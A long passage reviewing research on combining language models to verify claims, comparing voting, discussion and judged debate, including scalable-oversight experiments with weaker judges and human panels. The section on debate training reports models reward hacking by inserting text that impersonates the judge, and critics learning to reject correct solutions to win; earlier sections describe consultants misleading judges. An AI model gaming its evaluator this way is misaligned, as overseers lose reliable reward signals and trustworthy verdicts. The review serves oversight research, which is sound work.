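In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue that in science an unsupported conclusion can do more harm than no conclusion. Their framework breaks a claim into minimal conditions and compares each with the evidence before deciding whether to answer. Applied to the drug claim, this would separate "the patients had high blood pressure", which the abstract confirms, from "fewer of them died", for which it gives no data. The system could then abstain and name the missing condition, which is more useful to a researcher than just answering "uncertain".

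Voting makes it possible to choose how cautious the system is. Kostka and Chudziak, in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, lower an ensemble's confidence in a claim when its members disagree. They use labelled claims to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the expected false discovery rate below a set limit. At a limit of 2%, their method had a recall of 71.7%, compared with 47.4% for simpler baselines. The guarantee holds only if new claims resemble the labelled ones, including in the proportion that are supported. The method also relies on disagreement between members, which discussion tends to remove.

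### Debating only when the articles disagree

The health-claim system of Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, starts with a vote and turns to debate when the vote is close. The votes come from articles, though, and not from evaluators. GPT-4o searches the web for ten articles about a claim and decides for each whether it supports the claim (*v* = 1) or refutes it (*v* = −1). Each article has a weight *w* from 0 to 6, one point for each feature of a scientific paper that it contains, such as an experimental setup or a section on limitations. A third value, *r*, is 1 for relevant articles and 0 for others. The agreement score is

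*σ* = Σ *rwv* / Σ *rw*.

If *σ* is at least 0.7 or at most −0.7, the system decides by vote. Suppose all ten articles are relevant and have equal weight. If nine support the claim and one refutes it, *σ* is 0.8 and the system accepts the claim. If eight support it and two refute it, *σ* is 0.6 and the claim goes to a debate. One agent then argues from the supporting articles and another from the refuting ones, for up to five rounds, until a judge reaches a verdict.

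| Result | SciFact | TREC-Health | HealthFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 188 | 113 | 327 |
| Share of claims settled by the vote | 64.9% | 50.1% | 58.1% |
| Macro-F1 on those claims | 92.0 | 88.6 | 84.0 |
| Macro-F1 on all claims, vote only | 85.5 | 78.3 | 74.3 |
| Macro-F1 on all claims, vote and debate | 83.1 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| Macro-F1 of an earlier single-agent system | 87.8 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

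Debate improved the results on the two sets of everyday health questions and worsened them on SciFact. About 66 SciFact claims went to debate, so the drop of 2.4 points may come from only a few verdicts. Each figure is also the best of three runs, which makes small differences less reliable. The gain on HealthFC was larger, at eight points, and is based on about 137 debated claims.

In the first stage, GPT-4o judged each article in isolation, and a formula added up the results. The debate added arguments, and it also first let a model compare the articles with one another. A single evaluator reading all ten articles might have gained as much, and so might several such evaluators voting. Chen, Tsai and Peng tested neither alternative, although a full debate takes up to 17 calls for the arguments and the judge's decisions.

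Two features of the design could also mislead the judge. The system gives each side the same number of articles, so if eight support the claim and two refute it, the judge hears about two of each and can't tell that most of the evidence supported the claim. And the first stage must classify every relevant article as supporting or refuting the claim, even the drug trial with no data on deaths. All three test sets leave out claims without enough evidence, so the results don't show how much harm this forced choice does.

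### Averaging different models when screening abstracts

Medical researchers who write a systematic review must first sort through thousands of abstracts to find the studies that meet their criteria. In *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews*, Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026) tested several ways of combining models for this task on 66,622 records from 28 reviews. The task resembles claim verification, with "this study meets the criterion" as the claim and the abstract as the evidence. The output is a ranking of the abstracts from most to least promising.

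GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered every criterion for every abstract, and a smaller language model turned the answers into scores. Akinseloyin and colleagues averaged the three models' scores and called this majority voting. In the discussion, each model read the other two models' answers once and could revise its own. In a third procedure, a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, graded the three answers, and the grades served as weights. No agent had to argue for a side, so none of these procedures is a judged debate.

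The table gives the share of reading that reviewers would save, compared with reading in random order, while still finding 95% of the relevant studies.

| Procedure | 8 reviews of diagnostic tests | 20 reviews of treatments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 53% | 48% | $13 |
| Average of three models | 68% | 61% | $111 |
| Average of three models after discussion | 58% | 59% | $526 |
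| Stronger model grades the answers | 59% | 53% | $1,613 |

Averaging the independent answers saved the most work and cost about a fifth as much as adding the discussion. The procedures differed less on mean average precision, which is higher when relevant studies are placed near the top. The independent average scored 0.341 on the diagnostic reviews and 0.462 on the treatment reviews, while the graded answers scored 0.345 and 0.452. Results varied widely from review to review, so these small differences could easily change with another set of reviews.

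Discussion helped the weakest model, Claude 3 Haiku, most. On the treatment reviews, it saved 43% of the reading alone and 60% after seeing the other models' answers. GPT-4o Mini got slightly worse on the same reviews. Discussion also made the three models' rankings more alike, so averaging them afterwards gained less. A team that can combine all three models does better to keep them separate, but if it can use only a weak model's final answer, it may benefit from showing that model the others' answers first.

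Voting's advantage may come partly from how Akinseloyin and colleagues computed the scores. For the independent answers, the scoring model used both the verdict and the reasoning behind it. After the discussion, it used only the verdict ("positive", "negative" or "neutral"), with the agents' stated confidence breaking ties. The reasoning lets the scoring model distinguish a clear "positive" from a doubtful one, which helps when ranking thousands of abstracts. A fair test would score the answers the same way before and after the discussion.

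## Oversight experiments in which a weaker judge hears stronger debaters

In the experiments so far, the agents that argued about a claim usually knew about as much as the agent that judged it, but researchers proposed judged debate for cases where the judge knows less than the debaters. Debate helps such a judge most when the debaters can quote a text that the judge can't read. When the judge sees everything the debaters see, debate helps some judges and not others. In one comparison, weak judges did better with two independent advisers than with a debate between the same two models.

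### Why oversight research tests debate

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out that if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches models to sound truthful without being truthful. The problem grows as models learn more than their raters know. Researchers in *scalable oversight* study how to supervise such models. Debate is a candidate method because an opponent as able as the speaker can point out errors that the judge would miss.

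These experiments need questions with known answers that the judge can't easily work out. Researchers either withhold a text that the debaters can read or use a weaker model as the judge. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. In most early studies, that answer was wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed this setup as a worst case of training on human ratings. It is also easy to beat, because the judge can't learn anything from which side the consultant takes.

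### When the judge cannot read the text

In the first experiments of this kind, in 2022, one or two rounds of debate did not significantly help people answer questions about a story they had not read. Michael and colleagues then tried longer debates between skilled people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations, which could reveal at most about 1.8% of the story per round. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single person argues for one answer, even though the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 was the debater or consultant, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two formats.

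The judges' mistakes suggest that more skill would make wrong verdicts rarer after debates but more common after consultancies. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a better debater would do less often. The consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, and a better consultant would do so more often.

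Khan and colleagues found that as they selected more persuasive arguments from language models, judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancies. With the strongest debaters, a judge model that couldn't read the story the question was about chose the right one of two answers 76% of the time. It scored 54% after a consultancy and 48%, about the same as guessing, with only the question. Human judges scored 88% after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with only the question.

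However, a language model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered about 62% of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing the story. If the judge can read the evidence, giving it the evidence works better than having two other models argue about it.

### When the judge sees the same material

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also helps a judge that lacks ability rather than information. Three of their nine tasks came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included maths, logic, science and image questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was either the same model or a weaker one.

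Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate also beat the judge working alone, but a judge that had the article did better still. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. Debaters in the earlier experiments therefore seem to have helped more by passing on useful passages than by exposing bad arguments. Adding rounds of debate made little difference, as did choosing the most persuasive of several drafts.

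Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose its own answer. In consultancy, the judge was then equally convinced by right and wrong choices. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. If the same held for scientific claims, debate would lead to fewer false acceptances but a few more false rejections.

The results may be weak because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates. DebateCV's gains from training its moderator fit this explanation.

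### Is the evidence hidden, too long or in view?

When a claim comes with a single abstract, the judge can read all the evidence. This setup most resembles Kenton and colleagues' six tasks without hidden material, where debate added little. A debater can't supply a passage the judge lacks, but it can still point out something the judge overlooked, such as the missing data on deaths in the drug example.

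Sometimes the judge cannot see the evidence, for example when only some agents may read confidential patient records. This resembles the experiments with stories, and debate could help a judge who cannot read the records. But if the agents with access are trustworthy, they could simply read the records and vote, so debate is worth the extra effort when the judge has reason to doubt them.

In science, the evidence is more often too long for the judge to read closely, and debaters could save the judge work by finding the few passages that matter. The existing experiments support this only indirectly, because each text was a single short story of about 7,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues say it is still an open problem to have debaters quote published literature when they argue about a science question.

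Quotations are also less conclusive when the evidence is a whole literature, because a verified quotation proves that one study contains certain words, but not that other studies agree with it. If eight trials find that a drug works and two find that it doesn't, the skeptic can quote the two accurately. The judge will learn that they are exceptions only if the supporter describes the other eight and the judge can check the count. The judge would therefore need a tool that verifies what the search found and left out, as well as one that verifies quotations.

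### One critic, with everything in view

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps a weaker judge that can see the whole problem. A proposer solves the problem and argues for its solution, and a critic, another instance of the same model, responds. After a second round of arguments, a weaker model from the same developer judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Because the proposer always defends its own answer, this baseline is harder for debate to beat than consultancy in which the adviser must argue for a wrong answer half the time.

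The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. A program can check the solutions to both kinds of task. The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone, the change in the judge's macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, and how often the judge checked the solution for itself.

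| Task | Debater / judge | Solved alone | Change with debate | Judge checks in consultancy | Judge checks in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
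| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped on the first three pairings and made no measurable difference on the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain on the first pairing fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this estimate more reliable, but they did not repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt.

A judge's macro-F1 score can rise without the judge getting better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. If 60% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything scores 0.375 and one that flips a coin scores 0.49, although neither examines the solutions. The error rates are more informative. On the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A judge that had only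 become stricter would have rejected more of both. The critics were providing real information, such as an input on which a program fails or an example grid that contradicts the proposed rule.

### The two conditions for a useful critic

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says.

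The test of the first condition compared the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge that saw the solution but no arguments for or against it. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic scored slightly lower than the judge (the gpt-oss pairing) or only 0.7 points higher (the weaker Qwen pairing). The debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pairing, including these two, so that ability alone is not enough for debate to succeed.

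For the second condition, the researchers took transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked through the problem for itself. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Once a critic had spoken, the judge tended to summarise the disagreement and pick a side. In the drug example, such a judge would note that the two agents disagree about mortality and choose the one that sounds more convincing, instead of checking the skeptic's point by searching the abstract for deaths.

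These conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish it. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell whether debate would help if only one held. The pairings where debate helped also had the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis and suggest that developers measure both conditions on their own tasks before relying on debate.

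Following the critics was also safer because, when they erred, they mostly approved a wrong solution and seldom invented an objection to a right one. By contrast, Parmar and colleagues' critic without tools often raised groundless objections, so a judge that followed it would overturn many correct answers.

### One critique is enough

Removing the second round of arguments made no measurable difference. On the three pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the second round in 94% to 99% of cases. Three model calls, one each for a proposed answer, a critique and a judgement, therefore gave the full benefit of debate.

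This agrees with Ji's finding that the second round of a discussion contained little new material. But the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study could agree with the proposer and received no reward for winning. A second round may matter more when a critic has learned to make misleading objections that the proposer needs to answer.

The researchers also tested whether debate helped only because it used more computation. On the code tasks, they doubled the computation for consultancy by adding a second, independent consultant, and they report that this did not close the gap with debate. The change, apparently measured against a single consultant, was +2.1 points (not statistically significant) for the stronger Qwen pairing and −5.6 points for the weaker one. They did not run this test on the logic puzzles.

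The test shows that adding another advocate can't replace checking a solution, but it doesn't show that debate works better than a vote, because the second consultant argued for its own solution and did not assess the first. Three judges who each examined the original solution and voted would have been closer to a panel of evaluators.

### Resolving the disagreement instead of arguing it out

If one honest critique provides most of the benefit of debate, the agents may not need to argue opposite sides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which two strong models try to settle their disagreement before a weak judge answers. The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two models had first given different answers, exactly one of them right.

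In *disagreement resolution*, each model read the other's argument and identified the *crux*, the premise or step on which they differed. It then stated its confidence and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. This continued until the models agreed or had taken five turns, and then the judge read the exchange and gave a final answer. In the debate condition, both models had to defend their first answers for all five turns. Jiang and colleagues also tested two independent advisers, each of which argued for its first answer over five turns without reading the other's arguments. The judges in the table are GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

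| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the stronger adviser | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Choosing between the two advisers' answers at random would score 50%, so these judges did no better with debate than by guessing. The judge alone scored far below 50% because the questions were too hard for it and it had to choose from all the options.

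Judges scored 7.8 points higher with two independent advisers than with debate. In both setups, the judge heard the same two models defend the same answers for the same number of turns, so the loss must come from letting the models respond to each other. Most of the loss was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, where judges scored about 55% with independent advisers and 38% after a debate. On the other two benchmarks the difference was about three points. When a judge can't follow the subject, rebuttals may give the wrong side more chances to sound convincing.

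Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and benchmark, and beat two independent advisers in nine. But the results depended heavily on the models, and independent advice was better on average with GPT-4o and Claude. Overall, the stronger adviser's first answer was more accurate than the outcome of disagreement resolution, so a designer who knew from labelled questions which adviser was stronger could have used that answer without the exchange.

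The judge did very little to resolve disagreements. The two debaters agreed on about 98% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. In practice, two agents discuss a question and the judge approves their conclusion. More than a third of the agreed answers were wrong, and Jiang and colleagues call these cases *agreement traps*.

GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its moves, and about 40% of those switches were from the right answer to the wrong one. The models' stated confidence would not have helped identify the traps, because it was fairly high whether they were right or wrong.

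Debate did better with more capable judges. For GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed debate by about three points with stronger judges. This fits Elasky and colleagues' second condition, since a judge must be able to check an objection to benefit from hearing it.

Jiang and colleagues left out every question on which the two models agreed, including those both got wrong. Their experiment therefore tests ways of resolving disagreements between two evaluators, and it can't show whether any procedure catches mistakes that the evaluators share.

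### Training models to debate

Most of the experiments above did not train models to win debates, although the theory of debate depends on such training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that it can make a judge's verdicts more accurate. Their judge could not read the story being debated. In 2026, two teams trained models on maths problems with nothing hidden from the judge, a weaker model whose verdicts served as the reward.

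In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high marks without doing the task well. When a weaker judge marked solutions alone, the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge. Its marks kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise solutions, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

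The critic needed a word limit, though, because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length. It was also told to confirm correct solutions, but it stopped doing so because it earned its reward by persuading the judge to reject them.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that debate training produced more accurate solutions than consultancy training when the judge was weak. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The researchers compared a single run of each procedure and had spent more effort on the debate prompts.

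Success in training therefore doesn't guarantee good verdicts. A developer who wants a better problem-solver can discard the critic and the judge after training, so their mistakes matter less if the solutions keep improving. But the goal of claim verification is an accurate verdict, and a skeptic trained this way would lead the judge to reject supported claims.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming and formal proof problems, selecting solutions without a critic favoured ones that fooled the judge, and adding an ordinary critic reduced this. Selecting the most effective critiques added no measurable benefit, but the main experiment used only 28 questions and could easily have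 missed a small one. However, in preliminary runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave no improvement over the judge alone.

Rebuttals had mixed effects. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, rebuttals improved accuracy on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped a judge they had deliberately weakened, but not their standard judge.

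### The missing comparison with a vote

Oversight experiments usually compare debate with consultancy or a judge working alone, and seldom with an independent vote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls procedures with several judges underexplored. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues averaged eight separate verdicts from their judge, but did so both with and without debate, so their results don't show what the averaging contributed.

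The hidden-text experiments still allow a partial comparison of debate and voting. Judges that had only the question were right 48% of the time, and a vote among them would not help, because none of them had read the story. A vote among models that had read it would probably do much better than debate, since a single such model scored 92.5%, against 76% for a judge after a debate. Debate therefore works better than a vote among people or models who can't see the evidence, but probably not better than a vote among those who can, unless they are dishonest.

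When the judge can see everything the debaters see, whether debate beats voting depends on which model votes. In the pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. Suppose a judge alone classifies 70% of claims correctly, a stronger critic classifies 85% correctly, and the judge does about as well as the critic after hearing it. In the shared-draw model with an error correlation of 0.6, a majority vote of three copies of the judge would reach 73%, so hearing the critic would be better. But three copies of the critic would reach 89%, also using three calls.

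The weaker judge is therefore useful mainly when the stronger model might mislead. An ordinary panel for checking scientific claims can use its strongest model for every evaluator, so debate needs to outperform a vote among several such evaluators. Elasky and colleagues could test this with little change to their design, because each critic already gives a verdict on the proposed answer. They would need to sample several critics for each problem and compare their majority verdict with the judge's.

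## Experiments with human judges and with panels that vote after a debate

Most judges in the oversight experiments were language models. In two later studies, ordinary people judged scientific claims, and both times they became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing a single adviser. In the newer study, judges also voted or talked to each other after the debate, which combines the two procedures. Voting made people slightly more accurate, but talking did not. The results for AI panels are harder to interpret because the researchers instructed about half of the AI judges to believe something false.

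### COVID-19 claims and judges with opposing beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who already hold strong views in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They screened 650 people and selected 68, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half skeptical of the scientific consensus. The 121 claims, each either true or false, came from a dataset whose labels experts had checked against journal articles.

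A judge first answered "true" or "false" and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate session, two GPT-4o debaters with access to the reference sources then argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them between rounds. In a consultancy session, one GPT-4o consultant argued for a randomly chosen side. After the debate or consultancy, the judge answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and each lasted about 11 minutes.

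| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and skeptics by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and only 4.7 for skeptics. The advantages differ because consultancy misled the mainstream judges and helped the skeptics. This difference between the groups was not significant in a statistical model that allowed for repeated sessions by the same person.

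The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, so a person's general view of COVID-19 barely predicted how well they judged a specific claim. The study shows that debate can help people on both sides of a controversy, but it is a weak test of whether debate can correct mistakes caused by a false belief.

The reported figures also reveal how many verdicts changed in each direction.

| Procedure | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned |
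|---|---|---|
| Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate did better than consultancy because it overturned right verdicts half as often, not because it corrected a larger share of mistakes. In consultancy, nobody defended a right verdict when the consultant attacked it.

The comparison therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Judges were right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the correct answer and 37% of those where it argued for the wrong one. If the consultant had chosen the correct side about 70% of the time, judges would have been as accurate as they were with debate. If it had done so 90% of the time, they would have been right in about 79% of sessions. These estimates assume that consultants would be as persuasive when choosing their own side. Debate is more useful when there is a serious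 risk that the consultant is wrong or dishonest.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative, though not by much. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between stated confidence, as a fraction, and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% would score 0.25.

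### AI judges with human personas

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the people with GPT-4o judges. Each judge received a persona that matched the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of people in the first study. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges. Every type of AI judge did better after debate than after consultancy. The researchers also tested AI judges on claims about climate change, but the human results cover only COVID-19.

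After a consultancy, using personas to imitate the human judges raised GPT-4o's agreement with their verdicts from 52.2% to 64.7%. After a debate, personas did not raise agreement, which was 66.1% with them and 67.9% without. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of true-or-false claims even if their errors were unrelated, so both debate figures indicate only modest similarity. It is unclear why the personas raised accuracy, and the result gives little reason to use such judges in place of real people.

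### Reading a debate before voting or talking

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. One statement in each pair was true. They linked each pair to a general belief. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to reject the statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

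Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters worked from their own knowledge and the judges had no sources to check, so the judges had to decide which statement was true rather than whether some evidence supported it. No domain experts verified the statements. One of the general beliefs scored as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

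In the human experiments, 507 people each judged one debate or consultancy. Carro and colleagues balanced the sample so that roughly half began with the false general belief, randomly discarding answers when one group was too large. Accuracy therefore started near or below 50%.

| Procedure | Before the arguments | After the arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
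| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, then confidence-weighted vote of three people | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The figures for discussion are the average accuracy of individual people, while those for voting are the accuracy of the group's decision. The gains for single judges after a debate and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant.

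In the single-judge condition, 92 people read a debate. Afterward, 19 of the 54 who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and four of the 38 who had been right switched to a wrong one. A group that starts below 50% accuracy can improve just by guessing again, but with random guessing, nine or ten of those 23 changes would have been in the wrong direction instead of four. The debates therefore probably gave people useful information.

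The low starting accuracy made a gain easier. If debate corrected wrong answers and overturned correct ones at the rates seen here, it would raise accuracy only for judges who start below about 77%. That threshold is rough because it depends on only four overturned answers. People with a false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but more than half still chose the wrong statement. Those with a true general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%.

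Carro and colleagues also had 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answer a question about a different statement on the same topic. The participants were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the result could be due to guessing.

### What voting and discussion added for people

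Carro and colleagues put people from three of the human experiments into 72 groups of three whose members had read the same debate, then combined the answers they had given before any discussion. Nobody in the human experiments took part in a vote, but this is a legitimate way to test independent voting because the voters never need to meet.

The majority vote was 19.4 points more accurate after the debate than before it, and most of that gain comes from the debate itself. The 324 people in those three experiments were individually right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% afterwards. The vote before the debate was less accurate than the average person, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts when people are right less than half the time, and this makes the later improvement look larger. After the debate, the majority vote was about four points more accurate than the average person.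 Its accuracy of 62.5% was very close to the 62.8% that the theorem predicts for three independent voters who are each right 58.6% of the time. The comparison is approximate because only 216 of the 324 people were in the voting groups.

Weighting votes by confidence added another 2.8 points, or two groups out of 72. This small gain is plausible because people's more confident answers were more often right. In the combined single-judge and human-discussion data, 61.3% of all answers after the debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with confidence of at least 85. Ji's agents, however, were no more accurate when they were more confident.

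Groups of two to four people talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to participate. Of 127 people, six switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. Their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, even though accuracy did not improve.

Of 105 human participants who talked with two AI models, nine changed from a wrong answer to a right one after the discussion and six changed from right to wrong. This slight improvement could easily be due to chance. The models had argued for opposite statements in the debate, so the discussion mostly repeated their disagreement.

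The evidence against discussion is that the same people were no more accurate after it than before. Their 62.2% accuracy after discussion can't be fairly compared with the weighted vote's 65.3%, because the first figure scores individuals and the second scores groups. A team that has already collected separate verdicts could combine them immediately, without a meeting.

### Panels of AI judges with implanted beliefs

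Carro and colleagues gave the AI judges their general beliefs through a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Judges with the true belief had a majority of one in half of the panels and were outnumbered by one in the other half. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels drew on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Panel and procedure | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
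|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Three copies, confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Three copies, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies, discussion with forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| Seven copies, confidence-weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| Seven copies, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
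| Three mixed models, discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed models, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Here too, discussion without consensus is scored by individual verdicts, and the other procedures are scored by group decisions. Only two changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests: the fall under forced consensus and the rise after discussion in mixed panels of seven.

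The design made a gain from voting very unlikely. If every judge followed its implanted belief, the panels with a true majority would always be right and the others always wrong, for an average of 50%. Claude came close to this pattern. After the debate, a majority vote of three was right in 95.5% of the panels with a true majority and 12.1% of those with a false one. Adding more judges couldn't help much, because four against three gives the same result as two against one. Voting gave no significant gain and seven judges did no better than three, but because of this design, those results are weak evidence about panels whose members form their own views.

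In panels of seven where the majority held the false belief, weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy from 20.7% under a plain majority vote to 42.9%, because a confident minority could win. Where the majority held the true belief, weighting lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 81.3%. The gain outweighed the loss only because the majority so often held the false belief in this experiment.

Most of the accuracy lost to forced consensus came from panels with a true majority, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. About 4% of all panels failed to agree, and these were counted as wrong. Overall accuracy fell by only about five points, so deadlocks may account for much of the loss. A system that sent deadlocked claims to a human reviewer would lose less accuracy from forced consensus than the five-point drop suggests.

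### When a judge is outnumbered

Judges in the minority were much more likely to change their answers than judges in the majority. In panels of three Claude copies, 25.1% of minority judges and 8.2% of majority judges switched during an ordinary discussion. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges switched, compared with 5.1% of majority judges.

This would be useful if minority judges mainly gave up wrong answers. Carro and colleagues therefore compared minority judges whose implanted beliefs were true with those whose implanted beliefs were false.

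| Panel | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among copies of Claude, a lone correct judge was more likely to give in than a lone incorrect one, even though the correct judges had reported greater confidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that the incorrect arguments may have been more persuasive, or that the misled judges held on to their implanted beliefs more firmly. The difference was not statistically significant in panels of three copies.

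In panels of seven copies of the same model, discussion corrected 7% of wrong verdicts and overturned 13% of right ones. Mixing the models reversed this pattern, and the reversal was clearly significant for panels of seven, where discussion corrected 27% of wrong verdicts and overturned 9% of right ones.

The variety of models may not have caused this. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, and the experiment did not test the two changes separately. Judges with a false implanted belief also followed it least often in the mixed panels. Some may have kept enough of their own knowledge to recognise a correct argument, in which case the benefit came from weaker implants rather than from diversity.

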